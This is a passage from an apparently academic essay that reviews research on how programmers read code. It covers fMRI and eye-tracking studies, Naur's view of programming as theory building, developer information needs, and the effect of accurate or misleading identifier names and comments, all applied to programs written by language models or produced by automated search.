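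Both studies therefore suggest that reading code is more like reasoning through a problem than like reading prose. Whether prior knowledge makes reading code easier is a separate question, which neither study tested well. Liu and colleagues named the variables "input" and "result" in every function and kept the first and last lines the same, so the functions contained few beacons and resembled the scrambled average function more than the original.

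Ivanova and colleagues used meaningful English names in half of their Python problems and Japanese translations in the other half. The Japanese names meant nothing to 18 of the 24 participants, yet the language system responded equally to both versions. The researchers suggest that people may not have thought much about the names because they didn't need them to find the answer. This is plausible for a problem of a few lines, so the result doesn't show whether names help people find their way around an unfamiliar program.

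Prior knowledge should show up most clearly as a difference between more and less skilled programmers. Ivanova and colleagues found no correlation between their participants' proficiency and the response of either system. They advise caution because the groups were small, and most participants had only a few years' experience in the language they were reading. It's also unclear what the theory predicts, because an expert might show less activity if reading is easier, or might use the same regions to reach a much better understanding.

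### A scanner test of familiar cues

The 2017 experiment was a more direct test. The eleven participants were five computer science students, three mathematics students and three professional programmers. Before the scan, they studied the functions in their normal form, recalled them, and looked at them again. In the scanner, they had up to 30 seconds to decide whether a function did the same thing as one they had studied. The functions came in four versions, with meaningful or scrambled names and with tidy or disrupted layout. For comparison, participants also worked out the output of unfamiliar programs with uninformative names.

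Brain activity was lower for the familiar functions than for the unfamiliar programs, in largely the same regions. Siegmund and colleagues interpret this as greater neural efficiency, meaning that the brain does similar work with less effort. They conclude that beacons ease comprehension.

The direct comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Activity didn't differ significantly among the four versions, so neither meaningful names nor tidy layout had a detectable effect. With 11 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The versions with meaningful names produced an early peak in one language-related region, which may be worth following up. Scrambling also didn't always remove the cues, because the words "sum" and "average" survived.

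The lower activity could have other explanations. Participants had just memorized the familiar functions, and recognizing a function is a different task from working out its output. The researchers acknowledge that people may have recognized the functions without understanding them much. Activity was also no different from that during a search for syntax errors, as one would expect if both tasks involved matching patterns.

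Even the response times are uninformative on this point, because the experiment's design removed the difference in speed that the theory predicts. Readers understood the normal functions almost instantly, too fast for the scanner, so the team scrambled the code until understanding it took 20 to 30 seconds. The experiment does suggest that people who have recently studied a program can cope with a version of it whose names and layout have changed. That could help someone who follows a search through many similar candidates, but not someone who sees only the final program.

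The researchers had also expected activity in brain regions associated with memory, because in theory readers retrieve plans from memory, but they found none. They offer three possible reasons: the participants had too little experience to have formed plans, the brain stores plans in the same regions that process code, or the theory is wrong. The behavioural experiments are therefore still the better evidence for plans.

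### The order in which people read code

Eye tracking can suggest whether readers know what to look for. In 2015, Busjahn and colleagues tracked the eye movements of novices and experts reading short Java programs, and of the novices reading ordinary prose. The novices read code less strictly from left to right and top to bottom than they read prose, and the experts followed that order even less. This fits Brooks's theory, since an expert who has a hypothesis should jump to the lines that could confirm it.

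The finding also fits a simpler explanation, that experts may be following the order of execution, which requires knowledge of the language but not a guess about the program's purpose. A computer jumps to other functions and returns to the start of loops instead of running a program straight from top to bottom. Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. One found no clear difference between experience levels. Peitek, Siegmund and Apel found a difference, but reading order depended more on whether the code itself ran straight from top to bottom than on the reader's experience.

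Researchers have recently begun to analyse gaze by syntax instead of by screen position. They treat each eye movement as a step between parts of the program's grammatical structure, for instance from a loop's condition to a statement inside the loop. In work of this kind from 2026, people who solved the task correctly moved between these parts more systematically than people who got it wrong. The recordings alone can't show whether reading systematically leads to better understanding or whether people who already understand the program know where to look next.

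### What the theory predicts for generated programs

If the theory is right, the parts of a generated program that follow conventions the reader knows are easy to read, and the reader has to work through the rest statement by statement. For example, a search such as FunSearch may produce familiar loops and sensible names around a calculation that was kept only because it scored well. Readers should get through the loops quickly and slow down sharply at the calculation.

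Grouping can also succeed at one level and fail at the next. In the robot program that LEAPS produced, a reader can easily combine thirty right turns into "spins on the spot". But that chunk has no apparent purpose, so the reader can't combine it with the rest of the program into a larger idea. This doesn't matter much in such a short program, but in one with thousands of lines, a reader might have to remember hundreds of such chunks that can't be combined further.

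Readers may trust model-written code too much because its style is familiar. In Soloway and Ehrlich's experiment, broken conventions hurt experienced programmers' performance the most, because they relied on those conventions. For the same reason, a fault in otherwise standard model-written code, such as a counter that starts at the wrong number, should be hard to notice.

Longer programs add a difficulty that a 20-line program is too short to show. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) wrote about plans whose parts lie far apart in a program, and warned that people who maintain software can go wrong when they rely on purely local clues. A reader may recognize a plan in the function on the screen and not realize that code elsewhere changes what it does. Familiar style within each function therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand how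 the functions work together.

The theory allows for readers to improve, since people learn plans from experience. If a search keeps using the same trick, readers who study enough of its programs may learn to recognize the trick as a unit and name it. This takes repeated exposure, so readers can't learn a combination of steps this way if it appears in only one program.

An experiment could test this view against the view that access to the text is enough. Researchers would give novices and experts plenty of time with conventional and unconventional programs that do the same thing, with similar length and the same operations. Experts should keep most of their lead on the unconventional programs if access is enough. If familiarity matters more, their lead should shrink, as it did for Soloway and Ehrlich, and they should need much more time to regain it.

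## The view that understanding belongs to the people who built the program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that time and experience are often not enough for readers to understand an unfamiliar program. In his view, the main product of programming is the knowledge that the programmers build up. Code and documentation are secondary and can't hold all of that knowledge.

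### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of an activity, in Ryle's sense, if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see how this law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognize new cases where it applies. Naur thought that no list of criteria could capture the similarity between such cases, just as none could capture how people recognize a face. He therefore believed that programmers can't write their theory down in full.

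According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond the documentation:

1. Explain which activity in the world each part of the program deals with.
2. Explain why each part is the way it is.
3. Respond well to a request for a change, by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

Here is an invented function for an online shop:

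```python
def amount_due(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 500:
        total = total - 20
    return total
```

Anyone who reads Python can see that the shop takes 20 off orders above 500, and running the function confirms that an order of exactly 500 gets no reduction. The programmer may also know that the shop chose 20 because delivery costs 20 and it wanted to deliver large orders free. If delivery goes up to 25, that programmer will know to change the reduction too. Someone who thought the reduction was a reward for big spenders would leave it at 20, and the existing tests would still pass.

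A one-line comment would have preserved this reason. Naur's claim is that for a large program, no amount of comments would be enough.

### The compiler and its second group

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group.

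The second group sent its plans for the new features to the first group for review. In several major cases, the second group had not used facilities that were already built into the compiler's structure and documented at length. It had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. The first group saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing design.

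Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years on, a member of the first group learned that the original structure was still visible but additions had made it useless.

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed and repaired it had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They needed little more than the annotated code and what they already knew. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

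These cases count against the idea that access to the text is enough, because the readers had the text, explanations of it and good reason to study it. But they are anecdotes, which Naur knew at first hand or heard from people involved. Nobody measured how long the second group had studied the compiler, so more time might have closed the gap. A lack of general knowledge may also explain some of it. Naur accepted that the quality of a programmer's theory depends largely on familiarity with standard solutions. This brings his view close to the one about programming plans, except that a plan applies to many programs and a theory in Naur's sense is about one.

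The compiler case also shows why laboratory experiments might miss what Naur had in mind. He pointed out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that give the right behaviour, but that some of these damage the design. An experiment that only tests whether the changed program works would not detect that damage.

### Whether a new team can revive a program

In Naur's account, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. People notice the death when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student works with a teacher.

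Naur called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from its documentation alone. But he also wrote that such a revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't quite fit the code. He probably meant that a new team can't recover the builders' theory but can form its own. He advised against trying this except in unusual situations, and thought the team would do better to discard the code and solve the problem afresh, at no higher cost.

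### What developers ask while they work

Researchers later went into workplaces and recorded the questions developers ask. In a 2006 study, Sillito, Murphy and De Volder catalogued 44 kinds of question that programmers asked while changing medium and large programs. Nine of the participants were new to the code, and 16 were professionals responsible for the code they worked on (jifengwu2k, 2022, *Paper Reading*). The catalogue sorts questions by how much of the program an answer involves, from finding a place to start to relating whole groups of connected parts, so it doesn't give the share of questions that were about reasons.

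Ko, DeLine and Venolia, in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), give a better idea of that share. They observed 17 developers at Microsoft and noted what information each one looked for, where they looked and whether they found it. Venolia (2010), in *The Next IDE*, presented the kinds of search that failed most often, including these five:

| What the developer wanted to know | Longest search, in minutes | Share of searches that failed |
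|---|---|---|
| Which code had put the program into its current state | 21 | 61% |
| The reason for the way someone had written the code | 21 | 44% |
| When a particular failure happens | 49 | 41% |
| Which code might be behind something the program did | 17 | 36% |
| What the program ought to do | 21 | 15% |

Developers searched 18 times for the reason behind an implementation. They found it five times, put the search off seven times and gave up once. The other five searches were still in progress when the observation ended. Excluding these unfinished searches, 8 of 13 (62 percent) were unsuccessful. The numbers are small, and developers may have found some of the answers later.

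By Venolia's count, developers consulted a source 302 times, but only 19 of these, about 6 percent, were to find out why code was implemented a certain way. Across all questions, they consulted coworkers most often, 83 times, which was about twice as often as tools, the next most common source. Ko and colleagues list the question about reasons among those that developers most often took to coworkers. They explain that in most cases the design knowledge was only in coworkers' heads.

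Developers needed to know the reasons behind the code to make practical decisions. To judge whether an odd value was a fault, for example, they had to know whether the designer had expected it and ignored it on purpose, or had overlooked it. They looked for hints in the change history and bug reports, or asked the author. One developer said of long design meetings that "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". All but two of the developers put off decisions because they lacked design knowledge.

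The table also complicates Naur's view, because the question developers most often failed to answer was about behaviour. Even with the code and a debugger, they couldn't easily find what had caused a program's state. Some of the teams were fixing bugs at the time, which probably made such questions more common and may have made them harder.

In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) asked Microsoft engineers to rate 19 possible problems in their work. The most common serious problem was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code, which 66 percent reported. Fifty-six percent said that understanding code someone else wrote was a serious problem, but only 17 percent said the same of code they had written themselves a while ago. This fits Naur's view, although people may overestimate how well they understand their own code, so experiments on self-written code are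 a better test.

Developers in the same research usually tried the code first and then walked down the hall to ask a teammate. They rarely wrote the answer down, so the next person with the same question had to start again. Adding a comment meant submitting a change to the code, and some worried that it would make them look like the expert on that code. Venolia framed the problem as one of effort, since recording a reason is worthwhile only if it takes less work than people will later spend looking for it.

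LaToza and Myers, in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, a study from 2010, asked 179 Microsoft developers which hard-to-answer questions about code they had recently asked. The developers reported 371 questions, which the researchers sorted into 21 categories. Rationale was the largest, with 42 questions, or 11 percent:

- Why wasn't it done this other way? (15)
- Why was it done this way? (14)
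- Was this intentional, accidental, or a hack? (9)
- How did this ever work? (4)

Another 12 questions were about the intent of the code, and 13 were about who had changed it, and when, how and why. Including these brings the share to 18 percent. The survey collected only hard questions that people remembered, so neither figure shows how often developers ask about reasons in general. The first question on the list is hard because the code contains no trace of designs the programmers considered and rejected.

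### Cognitive debt

Naur was mainly concerned with teams that had broken up. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey applies his idea to teams that are still together but use language models to write their code. Technical debt is a long-established term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds two other debts. Cognitive debt is "the erosion of shared understanding across a software system over time", and it belongs to a team rather than a person. Intent debt is the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons.

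In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) later widened the definition of cognitive debt to include the absence of shared understanding as well as its erosion. No one on a team with this debt can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do. The wider definition suits generated programs better, because the team may never have understood them.

The two new debts can occur separately. A small startup may have little cognitive debt, because everyone knows what the project is for, and a lot of intent debt, because nobody has written it down. Storey has also described the reverse, where the documents exist but people still don't understand the project.

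Other researchers use the term cognitive debt differently. Oertel and colleagues point out that it first described a decline in individuals' mental engagement, in a study of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) defines it as a poorly developed internal theory of how a system works or should work, which is closer to Storey and to Naur.

Storey's main example is a team of students building a product in an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together.

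Storey's explanation is that writing code by hand, even badly, forces people to form some idea of how it works, and that accepting a model's code doesn't. This is plausible, but one team of students in a hurry isn't enough to show how much of the problem came from using a language model. The wider evidence is also limited. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) calls research on the subject fragmented and says there is no systematic account of how practitioners recognize and respond to the problem.

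One of the warning signs Storey lists, that a developer makes a change expecting one result and sees another, could serve as a measure of understanding. Researchers could ask team members to predict the effects of a set of changes, then make the changes and count the wrong predictions. This would test understanding of the system as a whole, which questions about a 20-line snippet can't do.

### What the view predicts for a program without an author

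If Naur is right, readers of a program without an author can still answer questions about its behaviour by reading it, running it and changing it to see what happens. This may take a long time in a large program, as the developers at Microsoft found, but an answer exists. Questions about why the program was written as it was may have no answer. Readers also can't ask a colleague who knows the program, which was the source developers used most.

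If a model wrote the shop function, the person who asked for it could explain that large orders should ship free. But if the prompt didn't mention an amount and the model supplied 500, no person decided on that number. A developer who wants to change it might spend an afternoon looking for the policy behind it. Ko and colleagues found that developers were good at judging whether a search for information would likely succeed. They would have to relearn this skill for generated code, because a line can look deliberate even if nobody thought about it.

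The view also predicts that readers will have more trouble changing such programs than describing them. Like the second compiler group, they may make changes that work but don't suit the design. This matters less if the program has no coherent design, which is possible when a search assembled it from code that scored well.

### Whether a search-produced program has reasons beyond its score

Someone who asks "Why is this line here?" may want to know what a person intended by it or how it got there. For most lines in a search-produced program, nobody intended anything. A log may record which candidate introduced the line, but if that candidate changed several lines at once, the log won't show whether this one helped.

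A third meaning is what the line contributes now, which a reader can investigate without an author. The simplest method is to delete the line, run the program again and compare the scores. This can mislead when two lines do the same job, because deleting either one has no effect but deleting both ruins the program. The method also covers only the cases in the test. If a line doesn't affect the score but changes what the program does in other cases, nobody can say whether that is a fault unless the people who set up the search had a view about those cases.

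A program produced by search can therefore have reasons that don't depend on an author. The mathematicians who read FunSearch's program for cap sets found a symmetry that helped explain why it worked, although nobody had put it there. The long run of right turns in the robot program may have no such explanation. But people wrote the score and the skeleton program, and they can give ordinary reasons for their choices.

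When a language model writes the candidates, a line may also reflect patterns the model learned from human code. For instance, the model might include a check for an empty list because programmers often do, whether or not their reason applies to the new program.

Naur's third ability, responding to a request for change, may matter less here. People can change the score and run the search again instead of editing a program they don't understand. This resembles Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start afresh. Storey similarly suggests having an agent reimplement a feature to rebuild understanding, now that code is easy to generate. But Naur expected the new team to build a theory while solving the problem again. If the search solves it, the team gets another program that nobody understands yet.

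### Inherited systems and reverse engineering

An obvious objection to Naur is that people maintain programs whose builders have left. He would reply that such programs are rarely quite dead, because the new programmers usually have some contact with people who knew the original. Almost every team that LaToza, Venolia and DeLine studied had a "team historian", often the person who had been with the code longest, and the historian often mentored newcomers.

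Reverse engineering is harder to reconcile with Naur's view. Reverse engineers work out how a program operates without help from its authors, often from machine code without the original names and comments. They run the program, watch what it reads and writes, and test guesses by changing its input. Their successes show that people can learn a great deal about a program from the program alone.

This is stronger evidence for the prediction about behaviour than against the prediction about reasons. Someone examining a virus needs to know what it does to a computer, but usually doesn't need to know why its author chose a particular method of hiding files. Reverse engineers also have an advantage that readers of a search-produced program lack. They know a person wrote the program for some purpose, so they can guess the purpose and look for code that would serve it.

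The newcomers that Sillito and colleagues studied were closer to ordinary maintainers, since they had to change a program they hadn't built. The four main groups in the resulting catalogue of questions all concern finding parts of the code and working out how they fit together, not the reasons behind them. This suggests that programmers can do a good deal of maintenance without knowing the original programmers' reasons, though the researchers were looking for what people need to know about the code and may have paid less attention to other questions.

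Storey reports that some practitioners go further and think it doesn't matter how a program came to be the way it is, because people can reconstruct whatever they need for the next change. Others compare developers to managers, who have always had to trust work they don't understand in detail. But a manager can usually ask the person who did the work, which weakens the comparison.

### What prompts, tests and logs can preserve

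Generated programs may come with better records than programs written by people. Some tools, such as GitHub's Spec Kit, have developers write down requirements and plans before a model produces any code. Others, such as SpecStory, save the conversations between developer and model. If a developer discussed two designs with a model and chose one, the transcript includes the rejected design, whereas a hallway conversation would have left no record of it. People who read the code later may or may not use these records.

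Records also go out of date, as Storey found while building a tool for keeping them. One evening, Storey made more than 20 changes to the tool with AI assistance and recorded none of the decisions behind them. The next day, an automated check of the changes against the project's records showed that one new design contradicted a decision still marked as accepted. A new colleague who trusted the record would have believed the opposite of what the code did.

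The new design gave each team of students its own site and database. When the tool asked why, Storey answered that it was a stopgap to save time and make the software easy to deploy. Someone reading only the code could reasonably have taken the separation for a privacy measure and worked hard to preserve it. Storey could correct that mistake because a person had made the decision, but couldn't have if an agent had made it alone.

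Tests have a similar limit. Storey recommends that people design tests to express what a program is for, so that a failure shows that the program has drifted from its purpose. In the shop example, a test that a model derived from the finished code would check that an order of 600 costs 580. That test would fail when someone correctly raised the reduction to 25.

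## Whether names and comments in generated code help or mislead

A program runs the same way whatever its variables are named. Names and comments are for people, and they let an author explain most directly what the code is for. In a generated program, a language model may have written them too, so a reader can't assume that a person chose them to explain what the code was meant to do.

If readers can understand a program from its text alone, a false name should only slow them down, because the statements still show what the program does. If they rely on what they already know, a false name can evoke that knowledge as easily as a true one and quickly lead them to a wrong conclusion. In Naur's account, a good name preserves a little of the programmers' theory of the program. A name that nobody chose can look just as informative without reflecting any such theory.

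### One function with three sets of names

This invented function takes three pieces of text:

```python
def swap_letters(text, old_letters, new_letters):
    result = ""
    for letter in text:
        position = old_letters.find(letter)
        if position >= 0:
            letter = new_letters[position]
        result = result + letter
    return result
```

The function goes through the first text one letter at a time and uses "find" to get each letter's position in the second text, counting from 0, or −1 if the letter is absent. If the letter is there, the function replaces it with the letter at the same position in the third text. Given "hello", "el" and "ip", it turns the e into an i and each l into a p, and returns "hippo".

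The names could also be empty or false:

| True names | Empty names | False names |
|---|---|---|
| swap_letters | f | replace_phrase |
| text | a | text |
| old_letters | b | old_phrase |
| new_letters | c | new_phrase |
| result | d | result |
| letter | e | part |
| position | g | position |

With the true names, a top-down reader expects the function to replace some letters with others, finds the code that pairs old letters with new ones, and correctly predicts "hippo".

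With the empty names, the reader has to trace the statements, as with the scrambled average function. This takes longer, but no name suggests a wrong answer.

With the false names, the reader expects the function to replace one phrase with another, like the search-and-replace command in a word processor. The code seems to confirm this, since it searches "old_phrase" and takes something from "new_phrase". The reader predicts "hiplo", because replacing "el" with "ip" leaves the second "l" unchanged. It is easy to miss that the loop goes through the text one letter at a time and looks for each letter in "old_phrase". A quick test may not reveal the mistake either, because replacing "l" with "x" gives "hexxo" under both interpretations.

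### How much accurate names help

In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues compared full words, abbreviations and single letters as identifier names. Their 128 participants ranged from students to professionals with over forty years of experience. Each read up to twelve functions of 8 to 36 lines. Half the functions came from textbooks and half from production code, and all were shown without comments and with the function names hidden. The researchers asked participants to read each function for a minute or two, then describe its purpose from memory. Two of the researchers graded the descriptions from 0 to 5.

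The average grade was 3.91 with full words, 3.72 with abbreviations and 3.10 with letters. The grades for words and abbreviations didn't differ significantly, but both were higher than the grade for letters. Participants were also most confident in their own descriptions with full words and least confident with letters.

Individually, only three of the twelve functions showed a significant difference. One of these lists prime numbers using the sieve of Eratosthenes, and its full-word version contained a variable named "isPrimeNumber", which nearly states what the function does. Descriptions of that version averaged 4.98. For quicksort, a well-known sorting method, participants did no worse with single letters than with words, presumably because many of them recognized the structure of the code. So names seem to matter most when the code itself is unfamiliar, as it often is when an automated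 search has produced the calculation.

In a 2017 experiment, 72 professional C# developers looked for faults in 15-line functions (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*). One function, for example, should have joined two lists end to end but put each item of the second list one place after the matching item of the first. The developers found 0.78 faults per minute when the names were words, 0.65 when they were abbreviations and 0.66 when they were single letters, so they were about 19 percent faster with words than with either alternative. Naming style had no significant effect on how quickly they found syntax errors, which suggests that the words helped them understand what the code did.

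Abbreviations did worse here than in the experiment by Lawrie and colleagues, probably because they kept less of each word. "isPriNum" is easy to read as "is prime number", but few people would guess that "rqs" stands for "request".

Hofmeister and colleagues also gave each function a header comment that stated its purpose and explained every variable. Developers spent more time on this comment when the names were uninformative. The advantage of using words as names might well have been larger without it. The researchers suspect that names matter more in longer programs, but note that people may learn the abbreviations in a program they use often.

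*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether longer names help even more. The study compared short names such as "parts" with descriptive ones such as "singleWordParts" in 27-line Java programs. Its 88 participants, with a median age of 23, found faults about 14 percent faster with the descriptive names, saving roughly 30 seconds, and scrolled back and forth less. The effect was small and barely statistically significant.

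The gain was clear only in the more experienced half of the group, whose average time fell from 208 to 160 seconds. For the others, it fell from 238 to 226, which could easily be chance. This fits the theory that names help by activating knowledge the reader already has. But Schankin and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't show that the two halves really differed. By contrast, Lawrie and colleagues found that uninformative names did more harm to people who were less comfortable with the programming languages than to the rest.

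Other experiments found no benefit. In *Meaningful identifier names* (2017), people could modify functions about equally well with different variable names, including single letters. This may be partly because programmers strongly associate certain letters with certain meanings, as a survey in the same paper found. In *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021), Wilson reviewed this paper, the one by Hofmeister and colleagues, and a third that found no difference between abbreviated and full names. Wilson concluded that the choice was probably not worth worrying about.

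Informative names help modestly with short functions, and the benefit depends on the task. It also depends on the names being accurate. Schankin and colleagues chose names that described each part as precisely as possible, and the other two teams made sure their full words were meaningful. A reader of generated code gets the same benefit only if its names are equally accurate.

### When names are worse than single letters

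Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, tested the variable names that programmers had given in six functions of 15 to 30 lines from popular Java libraries. They hid the functions' own names and asked nine professional developers what each function did. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names, while others first saw single letters in their place, assigned in alphabetical order. The researchers revealed some of the original names once a developer had answered or ten minutes had passed, and revealed the rest later.

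The table shows how long developers took to answer correctly for five of the functions. The times for replaceChars with original names also include those for wrong answers.

| Function | What it does | Minutes with original names | Minutes starting with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse | Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 | 7–19 |
| indexOfAny | Finds where any of several pieces of text first appears | 2–7 | 12.5–22 |
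| substringsBetween | Collects the text between pairs of markers | 6–15 | 15–18 |
| repeat | Repeats a text a given number of times | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 |
| replaceChars | Swaps some letters for others | 4.5–10 (half the answers wrong) | 8–12 |

For the first three functions, the original names saved a lot of time and drew attention to details. In "reverse", a "-1" shows that the reversed part stops just before the end position. Everyone who started with letters in place of names missed this until they saw the name "endIndexExclusive", even though some had noticed the "-1".

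The function replaceChars does the same job as the invented example above. Its inputs are named "searchChars" and "replaceChars". Three of the four developers who saw these names from the start wrongly said within minutes that the function was an ordinary search-and-replace. One of them looked further and corrected the mistake, but the other two kept their first idea. All the developers who started with letters in place of the names understood the function correctly.

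The original names fit the inputs, which do contain characters to search for and characters to replace them with, but they suggested a more familiar operation than the one in the code. An accurate name can therefore mislead readers, and a check that only looks for contradictions between names and code could miss the problem.

The sixth function, abbreviateMiddle, shortens a text by replacing its middle. One variable holds a number, but its misspelled name, "targetSting", suggests a string (a piece of text). Of the developers who saw the original names from the start, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Those who began with letters in place of the names all succeeded, in about the same time. Developers also had trouble believing that anyone would want such a function. Readers may often react this way to search-produced programs, because a search can keep an odd operation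 as long as it scores well.

With so few developers, the error rates are very uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show that people do better if they never see a misleading name, because the developers who began with letters saw the original names later. They may have avoided the mistake because they had already studied the statements and could judge the names against them.

Avidan and Feitelson judged three of the six functions they chose to contain problematic names, though they hadn't looked for bad names when choosing them. Names in human-written code are clearly not a perfect standard, but a colleague puzzled by a name like "targetSting" can sometimes ask the person who wrote it what it was for.

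### The mental effort of reading misleading names

Misleading names may also increase the mental effort of reading code. *The Effect of Poor Source Code Lexicon and Readability* (Fakhoury, Ma and colleagues, 2018) measured this effort with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to detect changes in blood oxygen while people work at an ordinary computer. The study looked at "linguistic antipatterns", which are conflicts between what a name or comment suggests and what the code does. For example, a function whose name begins with "set" sounds as if it only stores a value, but it might also return one. Mental effort was significantly higher when the code contained such conflicts.

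*Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers' Cognitive Load* (Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues), a follow-up with 25 students, used the same method while participants looked for bugs. Misleading names raised mental effort throughout the code, not only at the names. Participants were also slower and less successful. The difficulty they reported didn't correlate with their measured effort, so people may not realize how much trouble a bad name is causing them.

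It's less clear how much naming matters over a whole repair job. One experiment used the same imaging method on 28 people while they found a fault, edited the code and checked the result. The way names were constructed affected mental effort but had no significant effect on total time or correctness. Running the program may have given people enough information to make up for poor names. The experiment didn't test whether false names mislead.

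### Names supplied by a machine

Programs distributed as machine code have usually lost the names of their local variables. A decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code, therefore has to use placeholders such as "v1" and "v2". Jaffe, Lacomis and colleagues (2018), in *Meaningful Variable Names for Decompiled Code*, treated choosing better names as a translation problem. Such a system learns from code with its original names, then predicts likely names for new code.

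A predicted name is therefore a guess about what a programmer would probably have written. The guess may be very good when the code does something common. But if the code does something unusual that resembles a common operation, the system may choose the common operation's name, much as the developers mistook replaceChars for ordinary search-and-replace. The name would then mislead readers in unusual code, where an accurate one would help most.

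Scoring such a system by comparing its predicted names with the originals doesn't test whether the names help. The system would get full marks for reproducing "targetSting" but lose them for choosing a better name, and it might also lose them for choosing an equally good synonym. People often disagree about names too. Avidan and Feitelson cite research in which two people had less than a one in five chance of preferring the same word for something.

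A more informative test would show people only the names in a function and ask them to predict its output for a few inputs. Running the function would then show how often the names had misled them. For the invented function, "hello", "el" and "ip" would be good inputs, but replacing "l" with "x" would be a poor choice. The same test would work for names in model-written code.

In model-written code, false names can arise in a different way. A language model writes a function's name and its statements in answer to the same request, so if it gets the statements partly wrong, the name will probably still describe what the person asked for. For example, someone who asks for a function that swaps letters may get one called "swap_letters" that replaces whole phrases. Such a name helps a reader who uses it as a specification to check the code against, but misleads one who takes it as a summary of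 what the code does.

A further problem with programs produced by search is that their scores don't reward accurate names. Changing "old_phrase" to the more accurate "old_letters" has no effect on the score. Names can also go out of date as a system such as AlphaEvolve edits a program. For example, an edit might make the variable "average_gap" hold the largest distance between some points instead of the average, without renaming it. If the new program scores better, the search keeps it and may build hundreds of later candidates on it.

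A language model can correct such a mismatch in a later edit, and the people running the search can ask for descriptive names, as Wang and colleagues did for their rock-paper-scissors programs. But this request only makes the names more likely to sound informative, so someone still has to check that they are accurate.

### Comments that readers liked

Comments can give more information than names, and a language model can add them to every line with almost no effort. In *The effect of comments on program comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read twelve Java programs of 16 to 24 lines and wrote down what each would print. Each student saw some programs with comments and others without, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. One researcher wrote a comment for nearly every line, two others reviewed the comments, and the team disguised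 variable and function names that would have revealed a program's purpose.

The researchers combined correctness and speed into a single, equally weighted score. They judged that comments helped with five of the programs, hurt with four, and had little or no clear effect on the other three.

The largest improvement was for a program that lists prime numbers. With comments, the share of correct answers rose from 60 to 100 percent, and the average time fell from 339 to 189 seconds. The largest decline was for a program that finds a peak in a list (a number larger than its neighbours). With comments, correct answers fell from 70 to 30 percent, and the average time rose from 191 to 272 seconds. Only about ten students saw each version of a program, so these percentages are rough.

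The results may be mixed because a comment about a line's purpose doesn't necessarily help a reader work out its output. A student who knows that a program finds a peak may still have to trace it to learn which peak it finds. The comments also gave students more to read, and accounted for about 23 percent of their fixations. Some students said that comments explaining the intention behind the code were useful, but comments restating easy lines were not.

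The students' opinions were a poor guide to whether the comments had helped. They rated how much the comments helped them understand each program between 2.8 and 3.9 out of 5. One of the highest ratings, 3.7, went to a program on which comments lowered performance. For the program that finds a peak, students who had comments rated the task slightly easier than those who didn't (2.5 against 2.7 on a five-point scale), although far fewer of them got the answer right. That difference could be chance, but the students with comments didn't report the extra difficulty that their answers suggest.

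These were carefully reviewed comments on code that worked. The experiment doesn't show how students would have coped with false comments, but it gives little reason to expect that they would have noticed the harm. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that students looked from code to comments somewhat more often than the other way, and some said that they skipped comments when the code was already clear. This habit might offer some protection, since students would rely least on comments about code they already understood. On difficult code, they would need the comments most and have less chance of spotting a false one.

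### Checking a name without an author

A reader who suspects that a name is false can often test it. Running the invented function once with "hello", "el" and "ip" is enough to rule out phrase replacement. The reader can also have an editor replace all the names with letters, work out what the code calculates, and then restore the names to see whether they fit. The developers who began with letters did something similar, and none of them were deceived by the misleading names. But they needed up to 22 minutes for functions of at most 30 lines. At 15 minutes each, a hundred such functions would take 25 hours, not counting the time needed to understand how they work together.

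Readers of a long program have to trust most of the names and choose a few to check. Fluent names make that choice harder. Readers can tell that a variable called "x7" needs investigation, but experienced developers who saw "searchChars" believed there was nothing left to find out. Model-written code in ordinary human style will contain few names like "x7", so readers get little warning of which parts are risky.

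Running a program cannot show whether the reason given in a variable's name is correct. If a model had written the online shop's function, it might have stored the reduction of 20 in a variable named "loyalty_discount" or "free_delivery_credit". The function would return the same amounts either way, but the name could determine whether a developer changes the reduction when delivery costs rise. If the request never mentioned a reason, the one in the name came from the model, and the next developer may treat it as the shop's policy.

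## Whether readability scores and complexity metrics predict understanding

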